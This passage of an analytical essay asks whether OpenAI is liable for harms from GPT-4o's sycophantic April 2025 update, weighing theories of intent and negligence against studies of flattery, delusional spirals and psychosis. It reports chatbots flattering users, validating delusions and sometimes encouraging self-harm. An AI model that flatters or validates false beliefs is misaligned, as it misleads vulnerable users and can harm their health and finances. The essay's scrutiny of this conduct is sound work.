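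Negligence about flattery is much easier to argue. OpenAI admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. It added a reward signal that, by its own account, can favour agreeable replies, and it had no test to see whether this one did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the idea wasn't new. The missing test is better evidence of negligence than OpenAI's admission that it made the wrong call, because the company could have seen at the time that it had no test. The admission alone doesn't prove negligence, since reasonable people make wrong calls too.

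Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what the testers told the people who decided to launch the model. OpenAI says those people weighed the testers' doubts, so they can't claim they never heard them. They may have heard only that the tone was slightly odd, in which case they misjudged a vague warning. But if they were told that the model was sycophantic and launched it because the trial users kept coming back, that looks like taking a known risk.

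Whether the company foresaw psychological or financial harm is a separate question. In the second post, OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this a primary focus. That is a fair point about how quickly habits changed, but company leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails "got it on our radar". Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns dated from about 2020, when an app for artificial companions used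 the company's technology. They show that people inside OpenAI knew of the general danger, but not that anyone connected it with this update.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a post linking such flattery to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. After that, it could no longer say it hadn't thought of these risks, so the same flattery would be harder to excuse in June than in April.

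### What the plaintiffs allege

Plaintiffs accuse the company of much more than it has admitted. Many of the private suits belong to a group of California cases that a judge coordinated in San Francisco in February 2026. The order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists suits by Allan Brooks and by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025.

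Brooks, a Canadian business owner, alleges that in May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His lawyers allege in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that it would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. They also allege an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". If the claim about design is true, OpenAI knew that its product would harm some users. The claim about testing, if true, could support a charge of recklessness, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI intended to hurt anyone.

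The plaintiffs' lawyers rely heavily on OpenAI's own posts about the April update. These show that the company deliberately added the thumbs signal, but they don't show that it expected psychosis. The plaintiffs would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to prove that. The timing may help Brooks, because his conversations took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and explained what was wrong with it.

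His lawyers also argue that OpenAI was aware of his condition because ChatGPT was. They point to a message near the end in which the chatbot listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies. The same argument would apply to the woman with the business plan in the version where she tells ChatGPT that she is manic. Her message is on the company's servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

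Searching hundreds of millions of private conversations has drawbacks, including for privacy, that opening a letter does not. OpenAI can therefore plead ignorance of her message more credibly than a company that leaves a customer's letter unopened. Without evidence that OpenAI avoided looking on purpose, her message supports at most a charge of negligence, meaning that a reasonable company would have had its software detect the message.

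The Raine family's case concerns earlier changes to the safeguards for conversations about self-harm. The family amended its complaint in October 2025, and Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The family's lawyers will still have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, according to the article, which is close to the usual definition of recklessness.

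State governments make similar accusations. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI pursued profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Eight more states sued in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The company's published account of April gives little support to this claim about its purpose. A reward for pleasing people and a plan to make them dependent can produce the same chatbot, so its behaviour alone can't show which one the company had.

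### Hilbert's layers of intention

Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, thinks the search for a culprit with a plan is a mistake. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that human intentions run all the way through an AI system, even if nobody intended the harmful reply. A model can't learn without an objective function, a formula for what counts as success, and a person has to choose one. He distinguishes five layers of choices:

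| Layer | Human choice | In the April update |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system optimises for | Making users' approval one of the goals |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, model design and feedback | Adding the thumbs signal |
| 2. Deployment | Audience, instructions and safeguards | Launching despite the testers' doubts |
| 3. User interaction | What people ask for | Asking for approval |
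| 4. Oversight | Watching for harm and correcting it | Monitoring over the weekend, then restoring the old version |

Hilbert would have a court ask three questions at each layer: whose choice it was, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility it carries. The right-hand column applies his scheme to OpenAI's account.

Hilbert uses dice to explain how blame comes in degrees. Someone who makes a die with only one side knows how it will land, and so intends the result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die intends the range of results and their odds, but not any particular roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one chosen number (1 in 7,776). For any number at all, it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. The maker chose a die that could produce this streak, though not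 the streak itself, and is to blame to the extent that the danger was foreseeable and a warning or a better design could have reduced it. In this analogy, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides, weighted by its developers.

OpenAI therefore can't excuse itself by blaming the machine. Although it didn't choose the words "has potential" for the soggy cereal cafe, it chose the process that made them likely. Hilbert also points out that models vary widely on a benchmark of emotional grooming and manipulation, where GPT-4o scored 8% for safety and the later GPT-5.2 scored 90%. Developers evidently have considerable control over the weighting.

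Hilbert has a stake in the debate. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks Matt Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, who is one of Brooks's lawyers. These ties don't justify rejecting his argument, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

### Whether foreseeing harm is the same as intending it

A careful developer also chooses an objective function, so a company that spent a year testing for flattery would have the same unbroken chain of intentions behind its chatbot as one that never ran a test. Tracing the chain identifies who made which choice, but it can't separate the careful company from the careless one. That distinction has to rest on foreseeability, as Hilbert largely accepts. He writes that liability doesn't require anyone to have intended a specific output, only that intentional decisions made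 that category of output a foreseeable risk. This is very close to the ordinary standard of negligence, and calling it intent makes it sound as if the company wanted the harm.

A large audience complicates the question of intent, because an accident that happens in one in ten thousand conversations is practically certain to happen across millions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) quote a standard summary of American tort law under which people who act knowing that a result is substantially certain are treated as having desired it. Applied to chatbots, this rule would make nearly any known side effect count as intended, however rare. Car makers would likewise count as intending their customers' deaths, because they know that some will die in crashes. A newer edition of the summary therefore recommends limiting the rule to cases where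 the victim is a particular person or one of a small group. A company that knows only that some of its users will be harmed would normally not be covered.

Philosophers have argued about this distinction for centuries as the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. In the standard modern example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill people next door, and another bombs the same people to terrorise their country. Under the doctrine, the first pilot may be justified but the second is not, even if equal numbers die. A harmful act is permissible only if it is acceptable in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good is important enough to justify the harm.

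A company could argue in its defence that it aimed to make a pleasant, useful chatbot and that people's false beliefs were a side effect. Hilbert answers by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who called it "nonsense" to deny intending the means to one's chosen end. If people came back because ChatGPT flattered them, flattery was the means by which the update became popular.

But Anscombe also held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who doesn't know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's intentionally saws a plank, but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. OpenAI knew in April that it was rewarding replies that people liked. Until someone realised that this meant flattery, the company wasn't choosing flattery as a means. The essay Hilbert quotes is also awkward for his argument, because in it Anscombe was defending the distinction between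 intended and merely foreseen harm. Her remark applies to flattery that a company knowingly uses to win customers, but not to the woman's lost savings, which brought the company no benefit. The company would have behaved the same way if some guarantee had protected her money, so by Ward and colleagues' test of intention, it didn't intend her loss.

The defence is weaker for the version that OpenAI restored. By then the company knew that the model was sycophantic, and kept it for the sake of better maths, science and coding. The flattery was a foreseen side effect, and under the doctrine someone who causes a harm they foresaw needs a good enough reason, even if they didn't intend it. It is debatable whether those improvements were a good enough reason to keep offering a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people.

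Most people don't separate intended harm from foreseen harm the way the doctrine does. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment in which he told people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. When Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. He told other people the same story with "harm" changed to "help", and only 23% said the chairman helped the environment intentionally.

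The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so people seem to judge whether he acted intentionally partly by whether the effect is bad. Some philosophers conclude that the everyday idea of acting intentionally includes a moral judgement. Others think that disapproval of the chairman distorts people's answers. Under either explanation, jurors may call a company's conduct intentional because they already disapprove of it, which weakens the case for blaming the company on the ground that it acted intentionally.

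Knobe's chairman also knew more than OpenAI admits it knew. The vice-president told him that the programme would harm the environment, whereas OpenAI says its testers reported only that the model felt off. The story better fits a company that reads a report about delusional users, says it cares only about growth, and carries on.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the way machines learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers of learning machines sometimes can't justly take the blame for what the machines do, and that nobody else can either. The argument has four steps:

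1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The person operating it often can't either.
4. So, for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

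In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift properly, and the lift then adjusted itself. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error can't avoid such errors. He also thinks society can't do without these machines, so refusing to use them isn't realistic.

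GPT-4o is a poor fit for this. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, but OpenAI trained and tested the April version before releasing it. Memory let ChatGPT adapt to individual users, but the flattery came mainly from that earlier training. OpenAI was also able to switch the version off in about a day. Society had no pressing need for a more ingratiating ChatGPT when an older version was available, though it may need his other examples, machines that diagnose cancer or steer vehicles on Mars.

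OpenAI still couldn't predict what ChatGPT would say to the woman about her plan, as Matthias might reply, but she doesn't need to show that it could. Her complaint is that the chatbot praises plans regardless of their quality, and a company can measure that by giving it a few hundred bad plans. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. We don't ask drug companies for such a guarantee, but they have to find out how often a side effect occurs, reduce it where they can and warn people about the rest. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

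*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Between them are philosophers who want developers to take vicarious responsibility for their systems, much as parents answer for damage their child causes. On that view, OpenAI would owe the woman something even if it had been careful.

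The gap is a more serious problem when nobody runs the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises it for autonomous AI agents that may have no human operator and whose owner may be impossible to find, whereas ChatGPT has a known operator, OpenAI.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, accept that current AI programs lack human-like intentions. They warn that if liability depends on the speaker's intent, a company could escape it by using a program to communicate with people.

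Ayres and Balkin propose that when a legal rule requires intent, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. When a rule depends on a person's state of mind, they propose that courts ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. A company shouldn't get a lighter duty by replacing an employee with a program. If a human adviser would owe a client the highest standard of care, a company that uses a chatbot to do the adviser's job should owe the same.

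For their first remedy, Ayres and Balkin ask courts to presume that the program had intent, much as courts already do with companies, without anyone having to believe that it did. This differs from Hilbert's similar-sounding claim that the intentions really exist in the people who built the system.

Ayres and Balkin explain why the law is often more lenient with people. A speaker who fears being sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet, so American law requires a public figure who sues for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, but its developers may. A company that expects to pay damages for every encouraging word could train a chatbot to discourage everybody, which would hurt the woman whose plan was good. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this concern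 by asking only for reasonable care, not for a chatbot that never errs.

Their proposal would sometimes treat a company more harshly for a chatbot's words than for an employee's. If a sincere but foolish employee praised the woman's plan, a rule that required an intention to mislead would protect the employee, but under their proposal the company couldn't use that protection for its chatbot. They would say the protection exists for the employee's sake.

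In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Courts would then again face questions about the model's own goals, which Ayres and Balkin want to avoid. Researchers still disagree about what a model is doing when it flatters, so the question about reasonable care looks easier to answer.

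### How much fault each position requires

| Position | What it takes to blame the company | The April 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Purpose, if the harm was an end or a means; if the company only foresaw the harm, also the lack of a good enough reason | No sign of purpose; what the company foresaw is in dispute |
| Anscombe on means | Purpose, with flattery as a known means | Not on OpenAI's account |
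| Most of Knobe's respondents | Knowledge of the harm, and indifference to it | Only if someone told the decision-makers that harm would follow |
| Hilbert | Negligence, with more blame the more specific the company's foresight | To blame for the flattery, and for any harm that was foreseeable |
| Matthias | Control over the particular reply, or a failure to advertise known dangers | Not for particular replies, but perhaps for the lack of a warning |
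| Vicarious responsibility | No fault | Responsible, though not necessarily at fault |
| Ayres and Balkin | Lack of reasonable care, whatever anyone intended | To blame if reasonable care included a test for flattery |

It probably did include one. OpenAI had discussed the problem, its own rules discouraged it, and a competitor had been testing for it for years. It is less certain that a reasonable company would have foreseen in April 2025 that a flattered user might lose her savings or lose touch with reality. If the woman's conversations took place that month, she has a good case that OpenAI was careless about flattery and a weaker one that it should have expected her loss. If they were in the summer, OpenAI had already written publicly that this kind of behaviour could encourage impulsive actions, and resigning to start a business is a fairly obvious example.

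## Whether flattery causes psychological harm

A careless company is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. The maker of the woman's chatbot could concede that it flattered her and still argue that she would have resigned anyway. People who dispute that argument often treat three claims as one: that flattery changes what people believe and do, that it worsens some users' mental illness, and that it caused one particular person's injury. Experiments give fairly good evidence that flattery changes beliefs. The evidence that it worsens mental illness is much weaker, and studies of other people cannot by themselves show why this woman left her job.

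### Experiments on beliefs and behaviour

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants then rated, on 7-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

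| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattered compared with criticised | Willingness to repair, flattered compared with criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

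The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but still substantial for one short conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

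The experiments didn't compare flattery with neutral replies, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer. This matters a good deal if someone claims that flattery left them worse off than having no chatbot, but hardly matters if the woman's complaint is that a candid chatbot would have left her with more doubts. The experiments also didn't involve decisions like whether to give up a salary, and they measured feelings and intentions within minutes of the conversation.

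*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer project with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US census. It found the effect described in its title. Given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought the advice was better. If flattery makes friends seem like hard work, it may weaken the user's main protection against it, since friends are most likely to point out the user's mistakes.

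In a four-week trial often cited in this debate, OpenAI and MIT researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Personal topics left people very slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (by 0.03 on a 1–4 scale) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a 1–5 scale).

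More worryingly, heavy users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat for longer. Loneliness fell a little on average over the four weeks, as did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused either change. The researchers also didn't vary how much the chatbot flattered people, so the trial is evidence about chatbot use in general. Lawyers who cite it as evidence that sycophancy causes harm are overstating what it shows.

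### How a rational person could spiral

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was living in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfect reasoner can end up equally deluded.

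Their own example is about vaccines, but the model fits the woman's case too. Suppose that her plan is in fact bad and that she starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She says that the plan is good or that it is bad. The more confident she is that it's good, the more often she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of being favourable if the plan is good, and a 2/5 chance if it is bad.
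3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it flatters her, by choosing or inventing whatever best supports what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each favourable report multiplies her odds that the plan is good by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones take her from even odds to about 130 to 1, or more than 99% confidence. An impartial chatbot would rarely make her that confident in a bad plan, because most of the evidence about it is unfavourable. A flattering one can, even though it has no goal of convincing her of anything, because a few encouraging reports make her more hopeful, she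 then voices hope more often, and the chatbot answers with more encouragement.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but happened half the time with one that always flattered. Even flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made random false claims, regardless of what the user said, misled users less often than one that flattered equally often, so the agreement does harm beyond that of the falsehoods.

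They then tried two remedies. One was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which evidence to report but couldn't invent any. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear, because the chatbot could still select favourable evidence. If the plan is bad, each of the two pieces of evidence has only a 40% chance of being favourable, but the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. When she sounds hopeful, the chatbot can therefore give her good news 64% of the time, and she takes it for a fair sample.

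The other remedy was to warn users, who then tried to work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. This helped a lot when the flattery was constant, because users could easily notice it, but moderate flattery still misled some of those who had been warned. Combining the remedies didn't remove the risk either, since flattery is harder to spot when it relies on carefully chosen truths rather than inventions. Torres and Allan Brooks, the Canadian plaintiff, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on.

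The model shows that someone can spiral into false belief without being stupid or ill. It can't show how often this happens to real people, because its user learns about the world only from the chatbot. It also covers only false belief, and someone who is 99% sure of a bad business plan may still be mentally healthy.

A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages may do more than flattery to keep a delusional conversation going. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates sycophancy into mirroring the user's beliefs and reinforcing them, and finds that neither had as strong an influence as this consistency. A chatbot that called a user's plan brilliant on Monday may therefore do so again on Thursday partly because of its earlier praise. A company might then need to do more than make its chatbot agree with users less.

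### Whether chatbots worsen mental illness

"AI psychosis" is the press's term, not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) asks whether it should become one, and uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. A delusion is a fixed belief that doesn't give way to contrary evidence. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they become a clinical problem when a person grows more preoccupied with them, more convinced and more distressed. A chatbot that agrees with someone every night could plausibly increase their preoccupation and conviction.

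In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were labeled sycophantic, but that category includes restating what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. The 37.5% that credited the user or their ideas with grand significance is a more telling figure. After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time.

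These logs show what happened in some terrible conversations. But the participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They also did not compare the participants with people who chatted just as much and stayed well, whose chatbots may have been just as sycophantic.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that avoids that kind of selection. It used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, often of stories about persecution or a special spiritual identity, while outright fabrication was rare. Most of these users sought the validation and built on it. About 0.048% of all conversations contained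 signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. The researchers saw single conversations and not medical histories, so they couldn't tell who had been ill beforehand.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined the clinical notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, had become the subject of the delusion in six, and seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but 24 had received outpatient treatment before. This looks more like a risk to people who are already vulnerable or becoming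 ill than a common cause of psychosis in healthy people.

In Denmark, researchers found 38 patients with apparent harm from chatbot use, most often worsened delusions, in the records of nearly 54,000. All but four of the cases appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That timing fits the theory that a more sycophantic model did more harm, but it could also reflect the fact that many more people were using chatbots by then. Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the rise over time to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, thinks there are many more cases, since clinicians record only what they happen to hear about.

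Neither hospital study compared its patients with similar patients who didn't use chatbots, so it is hard to tell whether chatbot use caused the illness or resulted from it. A person in a manic episode may sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night. Coincidence is also likely. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice, and those are the peak years for psychosis to begin. Some of them would have become ill that year even without a chatbot.

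Individual case reports also can't show how a patient would have fared without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict his doctors' advice. The paper attributes the episode to drugs, though the chatbot may well have made it harder to treat.

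Simulations let researchers control the conversation, but they involve no real patients. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models, including GPT-5. Another model classified 37% of the replies as making matters worse and 53% as improving them. The simulated users' messages followed a clinical script of worsening symptoms, so the replies could not change the course of those symptoms. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* covers a test in which every version of ChatGPT that researchers tried gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages too often for clinical use. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives dangerous replies, but not how much those replies harm the people who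 read them.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Causation is indeed unproven, but the mechanism is plausible, clinicians in two countries have seen it, and chatbots demonstrably produce the kind of replies that would be expected to cause harm. It would be surprising if nobody's illness had got worse. How many people this has happened to is unknown. A study described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* may provide better data. It will match patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

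### What OpenAI's figures count

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people.

The number of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed, though critics sometimes treat it as one. Both conditions existed long before chatbots, and people who have them also use ChatGPT for ordinary things like recipes and tax questions. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been just as ill without ChatGPT.

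Detection errors also matter when a condition is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would come to 0.05% of users, or most of the total. But the method must also miss people who hide or don't mention their symptoms. The count also leaves out anyone whom flattery harmed without making them ill, including the woman in the version where she is healthy and loses her savings.

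Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's, but this is generous because the two figures measure different things and could be close by accident. Theirs is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worsening psychosis, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible signs of psychosis in one week, for any reason.

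The OpenAI figure does show that hundreds of thousands of people who may be in a psychotic or manic state talk to ChatGPT every week, so even a small effect of flattery on them would harm many people.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, in which symptoms improved significantly more among those who used a generative AI chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The Danish researchers also found that some patients used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

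A waiting list is a weak comparison, and Østergaard says the trials so far haven't impressed him. Results for one kind of chatbot also may not apply to another. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, covers programs that follow fixed rules or retrieve prepared answers as well as ones that use AI. We can learn little about late-night conversations with ChatGPT from a program that takes people through a set exercise.

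Flattery can harm some people even if chatbots have these benefits, just as a medicine can help most patients and injure a few, who can still sue. The benefits also don't show that flattery is what helps. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone didn't distort people's judgement, so a chatbot could probably comfort a frightened user without endorsing the user's plan. But the benefits are a reason to be wary of making chatbots cold or having them refuse to discuss feelings, which could take support away from people who have little else.

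### Whether flattery caused this woman's loss

In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The woman's complaint is about flattery, so the right comparison is with the same chatbot giving candid answers, not with no chatbot.

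Studies of groups can only partly help someone show that flattery harmed them. In the letters that Cheng and colleagues collected, 50% of flattered participants didn't apologise or admit fault, compared with 25% of those who were criticised. Suppose that flattery never prompted an apology that criticism would have prevented. Then half of the flattered people who didn't apologise would have done so after criticism. If one of the flattered people who didn't apologise blamed the chatbot, there would be a 50% chance that they were right, just short of more likely than not. This was a large effect in a controlled experiment, and nobody has a comparable figure for resignations or psychosis.

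Her own chat history will usually be better evidence. If she wrote that she would hand in her notice as soon as the chatbot thought the plan was ready, and did so the next morning, she probably quit because of the praise. If she had signed a lease before she first asked, she probably would have gone ahead without it. It also matters why the business failed. If the rent was twice what she had budgeted and a candid reply would have pointed this out, the flattery led directly to the loss. If a flood closed the street, she might not have been in business without the flattery, but courts don't usually hold a defendant liable for a coincidence that its carelessness didn't make more likely.

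In California, where the coordinated cases against OpenAI are pending, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm. A substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so the woman's own enthusiasm wouldn't defeat her claim merely by contributing. However, conduct normally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for two causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house.

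Causation is harder to prove in the manic version. Mania can make people resign on impulse, and she might have ignored a candid reply. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), expects companies to argue first that a user's excessive chatbot use was a symptom of an independent illness, not its cause. Her best answer is that she had told the chatbot about the episode, and a reply urging her to wait a week and call her doctor might have delayed the resignation until she was well enough to reconsider.

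If a user claims that flattery prolonged her illness, the company would normally owe her for the worsening, not the whole episode. Showing that a healthier person would have suffered less would not by itself excuse the company, because the law generally holds defendants responsible for the harm they cause even when the victim was unusually vulnerable.

### When a later act breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that frees a careless person or organization from legal responsibility for harm, even though the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they considered it the person's own free act. They made an exception where the defendant's wrong had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. A California appeal court accepted this exception in *Tate v. Canonica* in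 1960. Many courts also allow claims against hospitals and jails that had a duty to protect the person.

The weak evidence about illness therefore matters a great deal to bereaved families, who have reason to argue that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness that took away the person's control. The company has reason to reply that the person was already ill.

A crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation too, but not if the risk of such a crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a chatbot assures a deluded man that his neighbour is plotting to kill him, violence against the neighbour is one of the obvious dangers of that reply. A court could then find that the man's attack doesn't relieve the company of liability.

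If a dishonest supplier stole the woman's savings, the theft would probably break the chain of causation in both versions, since praising a business plan doesn't make theft more likely. If she died by suicide after the business failed, her family would have a difficult case in the healthy version, where nothing suggests that the chatbot made her ill. In the manic version, they could argue that its replies worsened an illness that overcame her self-control. They would need medical evidence that the replies made her illness worse, because proof of the illness alone would support the company's account equally well.

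### What companies could foresee, and when

A harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected that kind of harm at the time. This doesn't require scientific proof, because a company can have good reason to expect a harm years before anyone can demonstrate it. A court also can't fairly use what researchers learned in 2026 to condemn a decision made in 2024.

By 2024, researchers had documented sycophancy in the leading chatbots. A company could foresee that its chatbot would praise some bad plans and that some users would act on the praise, as people have always acted on bad advice. Delusions were harder to foresee. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen them in people prone to psychosis, but this was a hypothesis. He says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that it began as a "gut feeling" after he tried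 the programs himself. Late in 2024, the press reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used the companion app Character.ai. His death put companies on notice about the risk of teenagers becoming emotionally attached to chatbots, but less clearly about the risk of flattering adults.

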